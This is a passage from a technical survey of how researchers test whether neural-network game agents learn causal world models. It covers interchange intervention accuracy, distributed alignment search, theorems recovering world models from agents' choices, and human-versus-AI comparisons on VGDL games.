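Suppose that on the base board the agent has no key, the key is to its left and the door is to its right. The causal model predicts a move left. On the source board, the agent has a key and the door is above it. Setting *H* to its source value of 1 gives move = *D*. The door on the base board is to the right, so the agent should now go right. If it went up instead, the swap would have copied the door's direction as well as whether the agent has the key.

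The rival hypothesis is that the network follows colour. In this model, a variable *Y* is 1 if anything yellow is in view. The agent goes to the yellow object if *Y* = 1 and to the door if *Y* = 0. When both boards come from the training levels, the two models always predict the same move, because the agent has the key exactly when nothing yellow is left. To tell the models apart, the experimenter needs source boards with a blue key or a yellow coin.

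The table gives made-up results for 100 pairs with each kind of source board. On every base board, the agent has no key, a yellow key is on the floor, and the door is in another direction. After each swap, the agent moves towards either the key or the door.

| Source board | Key model predicts | Colour model predicts | Moves to key | Moves to door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow key on the floor | Key | Key | 98 | 2 |
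| Agent has the key, nothing yellow in view | Door | Door | 8 | 92 |
| Blue key on the floor | Key | Door | 88 | 12 |
| Agent has the key, yellow coin in view | Door | Key | 18 | 82 |

The key model is right on 98 + 92 + 88 + 82 = 360 of the 400 pairs, for an IIA of 90%. The colour model is right on 98 + 92 + 12 + 18 = 220, or 55%. On the 200 pairs whose source boards could have come from training, both models have an IIA of 95%.

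Either model would match the agent's choices half the time if the agent chose between key and door at random. The same would happen if the swap had no effect, because the agent would keep going to the key, which each model predicts for half the pairs. Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study therefore focuses on *impactful* pairs, where the causal model predicts that the swap will change the output. On its impactful pairs, the key model scores (92 + 82)/200 = 87%, but it would score zero if the swap had no effect.

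An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the input pairs used to measure it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that causal abstraction theory doesn't specify which interventions researchers should evaluate.

The 90% result would support the claim that the network uses a record of having the key, and would count against the colour label. The same test would help assess the class claim if the source boards had square and star-shaped keys. But it can't show whether the network represents the rule that keys open doors, because the reflex version of the key network would also pass.

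To test for the rule, the experimenter could add a variable *W*, "the door will open if pushed", which is 1 if the agent has a key or the door is already unlocked. The source board would have an unlocked door and an agent without a key. If the experimenter swaps *W*, the agent on the base board should head for its locked door. In the reflex version, only the flag decides between key and door, so swapping any group of activations should not have this effect. A network with a plain "go to the door" signal could still pass the test, unless some levels gave the agent a reason to avoid a door it could open.

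The experimenter would have to swap *W* itself, not just include it in the hypothesis. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA depends only on the causal model's output after a swap, not on how the model computes it. They therefore replace the causal model with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer each swap should produce. On a standard benchmark for language models, this worked about as well as a full causal model. That is convenient for finding a variable, but it also means that a high IIA doesn't confirm any step of the hypothesis that nobody intervened on.

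### Distributed alignment search

So far, the key network's flag has had its own group of activations, but real networks often spread one fact over many activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find variables stored this way.

Their example of a tiny network can be adapted to the key game. The network decides whether to push the door. Let *p* be 1 if the agent has a key and *q* be 1 if it is next to the door. The network has two activations, which are *p* and *q* rotated by 20 degrees:

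*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The agent pushes if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when *p* and *q* are both 1. On the base input, the agent is next to the door without a key, so the activations are (−0.34, 0.94). On the source input, it is next to the door with a key, so they are (0.60, 1.28). The causal model predicts that replacing the base value of *p* with the source value will make the agent push.

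Swapping only *h*₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), a total of 1.54, and the agent doesn't push. Swapping only *h*₂ gives a total of 0.94, and it still doesn't. An experimenter who tried single activations would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for holding a key. DAS works as follows:

1. Rotate both sets of activations by 20 degrees in the opposite direction. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1).
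2. Copy the first number from the source to the base, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate the result back, which gives (0.60, 1.28).
4. Finish the run and compare the output with the causal model's. The total is 1.88, so the agent pushes, as predicted.

For a layer with many activations, the edit is

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *P*)*R* *h*(*b*) + *P* *R* *h*(*s*)]

where *R* is the rotation, *I* leaves every coordinate unchanged, and *P* keeps only the coordinates to be swapped. In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS learns it by gradient descent, adjusting *R* so that the outputs after swaps match the causal model's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

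Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network receives two pairs of objects and must report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They compared three causal models that all solve the task. Before the final step, the first model computes whether each pair matches, the second computes this only for the first pair, and the third only stores the first object.

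In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the model with both comparisons reached an IIA of 100%. The model with one comparison reached 90%, and the model that stores an object reached 52%, where chance is 50%. Without a rotation, no grouping of units that the researchers tried exceeded 73% for the model with both comparisons. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that trained the rotation, so they may be somewhat inflated. The gap between 100% and 52% is still informative because the search was equally flexible for each model.

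A perfect IIA can also have a simpler explanation. In a second task, a language model had to use the fact that one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a part of the activations that matched this relation perfectly. But a further rotation split that part into pieces that identified individual words, with an IIA of up to 98%. Apparently the network had stored the two words separately, and later layers worked out the relation. The comparisons between objects didn't split up this way. In the key game, a part that seemed to hold "has the key" might likewise hold the key's original square and a list of squares the agent has visited.

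### With a free enough map, any algorithm fits

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map from activations to variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if it can be any reversible function: every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, as far as interchange interventions can tell. The theorem has five conditions:

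- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The researchers consider these conditions reasonable but acknowledge that some networks violate them. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs.

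The route network illustrates why the theorem holds. If each situation in the 200 training levels produces a different pattern of activations, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the situation from the pattern, looks up whether the agent has a key there, and writes the answer in a slot labelled *H*. After a swap, the map converts the slots back into whatever pattern makes the later layers output the move that the key model predicts. The route network would get an IIA of 100% for the key model even though it treats the key's square like any other, because the map would contain all the information about what keys do.

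Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks, on four language models from the Pythia family. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The causal model has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger language models learned the task, but the researchers found good alignments for all four. With randomly initialised weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

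The theorem doesn't cover those untrained models, because they can't do the task. Their perfect scores are more worrying than the theorem, since the map itself must have learned the task and used the network's random weights to produce the answers.

Even flexible maps didn't fit every causal model in practice. When the researchers repeated the task with pairs of objects, the causal model that stores the first object stayed at about 50%. They suggest their map was too small to find the alignment.

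### Restrict the map, test it on new cases, compare rivals

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on loose definitions of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets an experimenter control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't observed, so an explanation should also correctly predict its behavior in those situations.

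Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. The map's IIA was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training data, as one would expect of a lookup table, which has no entry for a new name. The 100% scores also came from held-out sentences, but those drew on the same names as the training sentences. The test cases therefore have to differ from the training cases in a way that matters to the hypothesis, which an ordinary test set doesn't guarantee. In the key game, an experimenter could fit the map on levels with round keys and test it on new layouts with star-shaped ones.

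Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. Information that a linear map can find is probably easy for the network's later layers to read as well. Muratore and Mathis give a different reason for using only linear maps. Citing Sutter and colleagues, they argue that a successful match means less when the map is non-linear. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task, as a useful measure should, while a complex map's IIA was nearly 100% from the start of training. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference for linear maps. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

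A test restricted to linear maps can also miss a variable that the network does represent. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate, though they know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A linear test may also fail because the experimenter chose the wrong variable. This happened with the first linear probes of Othello-GPT, which tested for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours".

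An untrained copy of the network is a useful control here, as it is for probes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on the task with pairs of objects. DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, so even a rotation can exploit random structure if the layer is large enough. Makelov and colleagues' warning that swaps can work through normally unused paths also applies to DAS, because its search can settle on any direction that produces the right output.

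Scores well above chance but below 100% are harder to interpret. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to compute "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", where *A*, *B* and *C* were each true half the time. Their first causal model had a single variable for the final answer. One location in the middle of the network tracked only *C*, but it matched the answer variable with an IIA of about 78%, so it could be mistaken for a noisy copy of the answer.

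Although *C* is the wrong variable, a perfect record of it would score about 81% if *A*, *B* and *C* are independent. In half the pairs, the source has *C* true, so the predicted answer is "true", and swapping *C* alone produces it. In the other half, the source has *C* false, and the swap gives the right answer only when "*A* and *B*" has the same value in the base and the source. Since "*A* and *B*" is true a quarter of the time, the chance of a match is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The total score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 81%.

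To find such errors, Li, Tan and colleagues look for groups of inputs within which nearly all swaps work in both directions. In this case, one group consisted mainly of inputs where "*A* and *B*" was false, so the answer was *C*. They then test whether the division is real by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. They added "*A* and *B*" as a variable, repeated the process, and recovered the full set of variables. In the made-up key experiment, 30 of the 40 failures involve a blue key or a yellow coin, so the same analysis would suggest that colour still has some influence on the flag.

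### Few tests on agents

Most of this work is on language models and small logic tasks. A limited search turned up no study that used interchange interventions to score a game-playing network against a complete causal model of its decisions. The Othello edits come close, but Othello-GPT isn't an agent in the usual sense.

A related method does apply to agents, though it looks at their behaviour from outside. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random change to every action an agent takes and record the effect on its total reward. They then learn a causal model with just two variables, a cause *Z* and the total reward *Y*:

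*Y* = α*Z* + constant + noise

*Z* is a weighted summary of the states and actions over a whole episode. The learning algorithm chooses the weights so that changes to the actions affect the simple model the same way they affect the real episodes. For a broad class of systems, the researchers prove that if an exact summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and starting point. This avoids one problem with unrestricted alignment maps, where many incompatible accounts can fit equally well.

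They tested the method on policies that swing a pendulum upright. One policy earned more reward when it swung the pendulum clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then swung it all the way round again. The method indicated that pushing in the negative direction near the end would raise this policy's reward. The researchers also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The arm did well when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and badly when it swung forward too early. Balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the outside edge of the table were harder to return, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

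These diagnoses are useful, but they describe the agent and its environment together. The variables are states, actions and rewards, not activations. If the method were applied to the key game, with occasional random moves instead of small changes, it would probably single out the route network, because one wrong step would disrupt its stored sequence. The colour network and the key network would both recover and finish the level, so the method would not distinguish between them.

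Tests of what a network represents also need a correct causal model of the game, which researchers usually write by hand. Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn (2026), in *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models*, describe how to produce one automatically from a game's VGDL description. Their method creates variables for such things as each object's position, whether it still exists, and what it carries. It then turns every rule into an equation that gives a variable's value at the next step. In the same style, the key game's rule about doors would become

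door(*t* + 1) = 0 if the avatar pushes the door at time *t* and keys(*t*) ≥ 1; otherwise door(*t* + 1) = door(*t*)

where door is 1 while the door exists. The player's actions and any random events enter as outside inputs, and the equations for winning and losing depend on how many objects of a class remain. Jiwatode and colleagues report no experiments, and suggest using the models to train agents and check newly generated games. They note that a model grows with the complexity of the game's description, and that it will be wrong wherever the actual program departs from that description.

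The compiled equations could also serve as hypotheses about a network. The easiest network to test would be a learned simulator such as IRIS, trained on the key game. An experimenter could take a run where the avatar pushes a locked door without a key, and replace the activations that encode the number of keys with those from a run where it has one. If the simulator has learned the rule in the equation, the door should vanish from the next frame.

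A policy is harder to test in this way because the game's equations determine what happens after each move but not which move the agent will choose. To predict the choice, the experimenter would have to assume something about how the agent decides, for example that it takes the shortest route to the goal. If the predictions then failed, that assumption could be wrong, and the network might still represent the rules correctly.

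## Theorems on whether capable agents must have a causal model

Interpretability experiments examine one network at a time. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that any sufficiently competent agent must have learned a causal model, whatever its design. They treat the agent as a black box, assume a certain level of performance, and derive what an observer could work out from its choices.

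### Coping with announced changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision. Its environment is a set of variables linked by a causal model. The agent may observe some of them, then makes its decision and receives a *utility*, a number that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The decision can't affect any variable the utility depends on, just as a bet doesn't affect a horse race. The best policy must depend on how probable the variables' values are, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.

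An experimenter then changes the environment through *local interventions*. Each one replaces a variable's value *v* with *f*(*v*), where *f* ignores all the other variables. It might fix the value, shift it or swap yes and no. The experimenter can also choose between several interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent learns which change or mixture is in force and has to respond without retraining. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible, and for every such change σ the regret must be at most δ:

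E[*U* | π_σ] ≥ E[*U* | π*_σ] − δ

Here π_σ is the agent's policy after the change and π*_σ is the best policy.

If δ is zero for every mixture of local interventions, the agent's policies determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence the utility, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

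Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. Their main result assumes the agent is told about each change. This assumption makes the result stronger, because an agent that isn't told has a harder task and needs at least the same knowledge.

### A lever and a door

A small example shows why such an agent needs causal knowledge. An agent bets on whether a door is open and earns 1 if it is right. It can't see the door or a nearby lever, but it knows how often each combination occurs:

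| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lever up | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Lever down | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The lever might move the door, or the door might pull the lever by a cable. Either mechanism could produce this table, so nobody could tell them apart just by watching.

Now the experimenter fixes the lever up and tells the agent. If the lever controls the door, the door is open with probability 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and the agent should bet on "open". If the door moves the lever, the door is still open with probability 0.45, and it should bet on "closed". So if an agent bets correctly after every change, its bets show which way the causation runs.

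An observer can also infer the probabilities from the agent's bets. Suppose the lever does control the door. The experimenter announces that the lever will be held up with probability *q*, and that otherwise someone will force the door shut. The door is then open with probability 0.8*q*, so the agent should switch its bet from "closed" to "open" when 0.8*q* passes 0.5, at *q* = 0.625. An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 can recover it by dividing 0.5 by 0.625, the value of *q* at which the agent switches.

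With the lever down, the experimenter sometimes forces the door *open*. The agent switches at *q* ≈ 0.556, which gives a probability of 0.1 that the door is open when it isn't forced. Since 0.8 and 0.1 differ, the lever affects the door.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.1, the switch could come anywhere from *q* = 0.5625 to 0.6875, so the observer's estimate could range from 0.73 to 0.89. A lever that only lowered the door's chance of being open from 0.50 to 0.45 might go unnoticed. The full proof extends this method to longer chains of causes, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and working backwards.

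### New goals in an unchanging world

This theorem doesn't cover games, where the agent's actions change the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended to them. A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers repeated actions. In this theorem, the environment stays the same and the agent's goal varies.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A *world model* here means any estimate of these transition probabilities with a bounded error.

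The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and its *depth n* is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, in which case its depth is that of the longest. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If so, its policy determines an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

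|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

As long as δ is below 1, the estimate's error shrinks toward zero as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that usually fails.

### One probability from an agent's first steps

The proof includes a procedure for recovering each probability. Suppose the door in the key game is stiff, so that a push by an agent with a key opens it only 70% of the time. After each attempt the door swings shut, and the agent can try again. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

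- step left first, then push the door ten times and open it *at most k* times
- step right first, then push the door ten times and open it *more than k* times

The first step commits the agent to one alternative, and the experimenter doesn't need to watch the rest. The best choice depends on *k*:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
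| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches to the left at *k* = 7. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from *k* and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the agent would switch at *k* = 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

An agent that achieves half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5) might switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, for which the general formula gives a maximum error of about 0.20 for this agent.

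Rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened on one push in a hundred, even a perfect agent would step left for every *k*, just as it would if the door never opened. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals needs to learn only the more common transitions.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no useful bound when *n* is 1, and a second theorem in the same paper explains why. An agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve on its next step even though its choices put no limits on any transition probability.

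Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. If kicking the door opens it with probability 0.5 and pushing opens it with probability 0.6, the agent pushes. It would also push if the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9. In the proof, every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, and the agent's choices can't rule out any value. Deeper goals, by contrast, require the agent to compare "more than seven times in ten" with "at most seven times in ten", which depends on the size of the probability.

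### Which variable moved the other?

An agent can know the transition probabilities exactly and still not know what causes what. Suppose pressing a reset button puts the lever and the door into one of the four combinations in the table above, with the probabilities shown there. An agent that knows the table can plan for any goal without knowing whether the lever moved the door or the door moved the lever, because both move within a single step and the probabilities are the same either way.

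Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. An agent that knows only the table would not know how to adapt if someone bolted the lever in place.

Transition probabilities still contain some causal information, because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. In the key game, they would show that pushing the door opens it only if the agent has a key. But they cover only states that can occur in that environment, so an agent could know every transition probability in the training levels and still identify keys by colour.

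### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues prove that someone who has the agent's policy, and knows that the agent is competent, can calculate the transition probabilities. They describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They also say that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that they can't make deeper claims about what the agent knows.

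A model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't store one. Suppose a programmer replaced the agent at the stiff door with a list of its first steps: right for *k* from 0 to 6, left for *k* from 7 to 10. The procedure would still return 0.65, although the list contains no probabilities. A list covering every possible goal would be impossibly long for most tasks, so a capable network probably stores something more compact, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

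The theorem also doesn't show where in the network the model is. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations must encode the model because they determine the policy, but this holds only across many runs. On any one run, the activations need only determine the agent's next step, and the 0.65 comes from comparing runs with different values of *k*. There may be no layer where a probe could find the door's probability or an experimenter could edit it.

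The procedure returns a table of probabilities for whole states, so the model also doesn't have to consist of objects and rules. If a level had three doors, the table would list what happens at each one separately, and it would look the same whether the agent had a single rule for doors or had memorised all three cases. The theorem therefore supports a version of the information claim that applies to the policy as a whole, but it can't establish that the agent has a shared code for a class or an explicit link between keys and doors.

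Richens and colleagues see advantages in working from behaviour. Their procedure needs no access to the network's weights and no labelled examples, and it works unchanged for every agent that meets the conditions. It also recovers how the environment changes, whereas most probes recover only its current state. They acknowledge that it can miss knowledge a probe would find, such as when an agent knows the rules but plans badly.

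They also criticise the use of internal edits as evidence. They argue that concluding a network has a world model because it responds sensibly to edits risks circular reasoning, since responding sensibly to interventions already amounts to having a causal model. This criticism seems too strong. The experimenters who edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board tested whether its predictions would change correctly rather than assuming they would, and the network could have failed.

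### One reward, and how much it reveals

The theorem uses unusual goals, such as having a door open at most seven times in ten. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) call this class of goals unnatural and ask what follows if an agent is optimal for just one ordinary reward.

They consider an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, about which an observer knows nothing at first, so every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The agent's policy assigns one action to each state, which allows *mⁿ* policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are negligibly rare. Learning which policy is optimal cuts the possibilities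 to one part in *mⁿ*, which amounts to exactly

log₂(*mⁿ*) = *n* log₂ *m* bits

This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits of information about the environment. That is a very incomplete description, because the environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities. It is also exactly the amount of information needed to write the policy down, so a plain list of the best action in each state would carry all of it. Harwood and colleagues say that their result does not establish what form a model takes inside an agent.

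The result also applies to some agents that maximise only their next reward. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals because the two results measure different things. For example, knowing that pushing works better than kicking rules out half the possibilities but doesn't limit either probability on its own.

### Memory, chance and average performance

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, never chooses at random and does reasonably well on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes all three assumptions by treating goals as bets. If one side of a bet is clearly more likely to win, an agent that does well on average can't often choose the other side. For example, if the better side wins 75% of the time and the agent achieves 95% of the best possible success rate, it can choose the worse side at most 7.5% of the time.

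An agent that can't see everything may need memory to bet well. Suppose the key game hides the inventory and the agent is standing at the door. The screen looks the same whether or not the agent picked up a key earlier, but betting that the door will open is good only if it did. If the agent's memory is also the same in both cases, it must bet the same way and lose in one of them. Low average regret on such bets therefore requires a memory that separates the two histories, as the key network's flag does. Nayebi defines memory abstractly, as any summary of the past that determines the agent's choices, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a flag or any other particular component.

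Even when an agent must distinguish between situations, its choices may not reveal the probabilities involved. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets on whether an event will happen can leave its probability unknown, since an agent makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. An observer can recover the probability by having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with various known chances of winning.

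Nayebi shows that an agent's choices can reveal what would happen if it pushed a door or kicked it, but not, in general, whether a door that stayed shut when pushed *would have* opened if the agent had kicked it instead. As in the earlier theorem, the choices also don't determine the relations between variables that change in the same step. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Training levels where every key is yellow leave such a distinction untested.

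### A model of the environment or of the agent's own habits

A predictive model found inside an agent may be a model of the environment, the agent, or the two together. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three kinds in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An environment model predicts observations from actions, whatever the actions are, an agent model predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts what will happen when this particular agent acts in this particular environment.

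The example environment is a hidden coin. At each step, the agent either tosses the coin again or leaves it alone, then gets an unreliable reading of how it landed. If readings are right 80% of the time, one "heads" reading makes heads 80% likely, a second makes it 94% likely, and a third 98%. A complete environment model needs infinitely many states, because the agent can leave the coin alone indefinitely and each further "heads" reading raises the probability again.

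If the agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice, the long runs of readings never happen, and a joint model needs only five states. An environment model limited to what this agent does needs the same five, plus one to mark actions the agent never takes.

A compact model inside a network could therefore predict the agent's experience perfectly and be useless for predicting what would happen if the agent behaved differently. Baltieri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask what a learned state is a state *of* before asking whether it is a belief or a prediction. This question applies to the probes that used OpenVLA's activations to predict how a scene would change, because they used runs in which the robot followed its own policy.

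### Do real agents meet the conditions?

Most of the agents in earlier sections don't meet the theorems' conditions. The route, colour and key networks pursue one goal, as do ordinary Atari agents, and nobody tells them when the game changes. Agents that lose to a frozen Pong opponent are far from robust to every local intervention. The theorems show that an agent with a certain kind of competence must have a recoverable model, but an agent without that competence may have a good model, a poor one or none.

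Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on an agent that violated their theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee the procedure's accuracy. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agent learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Even so, with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 after 500 steps and 0.034 after 10,000. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, which fits Nayebi's later theorem.

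But the agent in this test was model-based, meaning that it estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiment is a fair check that the procedure works, but it isn't evidence that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which an observer can recover the environment's dynamics from the *Q*-values of a model-free agent that can be given different goals. An action's *Q*-value depends on the probabilities of the states that may follow and on the values of those states. Each goal supplies another equation with the same unknown probabilities, so enough goals can determine them. The paper also reports evidence that better agents have more accurate implicit models. Its results don't cover agents that see only part of their environment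 or that don't learn *Q*-values, which excludes many of the agents researchers use today.

This work also qualifies Richens and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem shows that a general agent's policy must contain information about the environment, but it leaves open whether a model-free algorithm could produce such an agent. They themselves cite signs that model-free agents learn implicit models. Whether builders should add an explicit model then depends on which method learns faster and is easier to inspect.

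The conditions are easiest to approach in small, fully visible worlds with agents trained on many goals. Some existing agents accept new goals written in the formal language of the 2025 theorem, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying the procedure on them. In a key game with many possible goals, an experimenter could recover the door's probability from the agent's choices, then look for a matching quantity in its activations and edit it. If the agent's choices then implied the edited probability across many goals and at every door, the model would be stored in the agent as well as recoverable from its choices.

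## People and AI agents compared on the same unfamiliar games

Researchers compare how people and machines learn unfamiliar games, a question the theorems don't cover, by giving both the same games and the same information. They look at how fast each learns, what mistakes each makes and, where they have access, the internal activity of each.

Giving a person and a machine the same information is hard, but *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close. It tested 120 people and an agent that infers rules much as EMPA does on ten VGDL games. Players had 15 lives to get through four levels of a game. Some people played without help, others received a note from an earlier player, and the agent received the same notes. However, the agent was given the kinds of rule VGDL allows from the start, while people had a lifetime's experience of other games.

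### Steps to a first win

In *Reason to Play*, Botos and colleagues compared the recorded play of the 32 adults from the earlier brain study with that of eight language models, EMPA and two deep reinforcement learning agents on the same games. They count twelve games, six for each of two groups of people, but both groups played five of the same games, so there are seven different games.

The language models come from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families and were trained to write out their reasoning before answering. At each step, a model received the score, the inventory and a text list of the objects on the screen, with each object's colour and position. A key might appear only as "ORANGE". The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the growing record of the game, which included its own earlier reasoning. The prompt also described grid games in general terms and gave hints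 about discovering rules.

The two deep agents, DDQN and EfficientZero, learned by changing their weights. DDQN is model-free, while EfficientZero learns to predict the game and searches through its predictions. To give both agents a good chance, the researchers tried 256 training configurations of each for every game.

The main measure is the number of steps a player takes to win a level for the first time. The researchers compare each agent's distribution of step counts with people's by calculating how far, on average, the values in one would have to move on a logarithmic scale to match the other. If an agent needed exactly twice as many steps as people throughout the distribution, the distance would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69, assuming natural logarithms, which fit the paper's other figures.

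| Player | Distance from people's steps to a first win | Levels solved | Median steps for each later win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% | 32 |
| Language models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | no comparable figure | 40 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was the closest, with a distance of 0.28, which corresponds to a typical difference of a factor of about 1.3. EMPA's distance of 0.49 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6, and the deep agents' distances correspond to factors of more than 20. EfficientZero's figure includes the steps it spent on easier practice levels that the researchers designed for it.

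The distances cover only levels that a player eventually won, so a model that never wins the hard levels can still score as human-like. DeepSeek V4-Flash was the least human-like of the eight language models by this measure, yet it solved 59% of levels, the second-highest share. V4-Pro wasn't in the top three for levels solved, so it solved no more than 55%.

The solve rates are biased in favour of people. A person moved on to the next level after a minute, whether or not they had won. A model had to win twice in a row to move on, and any levels it never reached seem to count against it. An appendix table gives much higher solve rates for models, such as 87% for DeepSeek V3.2 against 76% for people, probably because it leaves out the levels a model never reached. The step counts also leave out thinking time. In one game, V3.2 wrote about 12,000 characters of reasoning before its first move.

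These results suggest that when current language models win a level of an unfamiliar VGDL game, they need about as much experience as a person does, while deep agents trained from scratch need far more. But colour identified an object's class, as in EMPA's 90 games, so the results don't show whether a player can sort objects into classes. Even the deep agents received a separate grid for each class.

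### Repeating a route that worked

Someone who understands a level after winning it should win faster the next time, because they no longer need to explore. People and EMPA did win faster. The language models took longer over their later wins, mainly because some of them repeated the exact moves of their first win, including the detours.

In one example, which closely resembles the key game, a model went to the door, found that it needed the key, fetched it and came back. On the next attempt it went to the door first again, as the route network would, although its written reasoning had already described the shorter route from key to door.

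A model that repeats a successful route may still understand the game, since a longer route can also win. But on levels with randomly moving creatures, the smaller models also failed to react when the creatures were in different places from the first time, which is stronger evidence of poor understanding. The habit of repeating routes was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

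### Predicting brain scans from a model's activations

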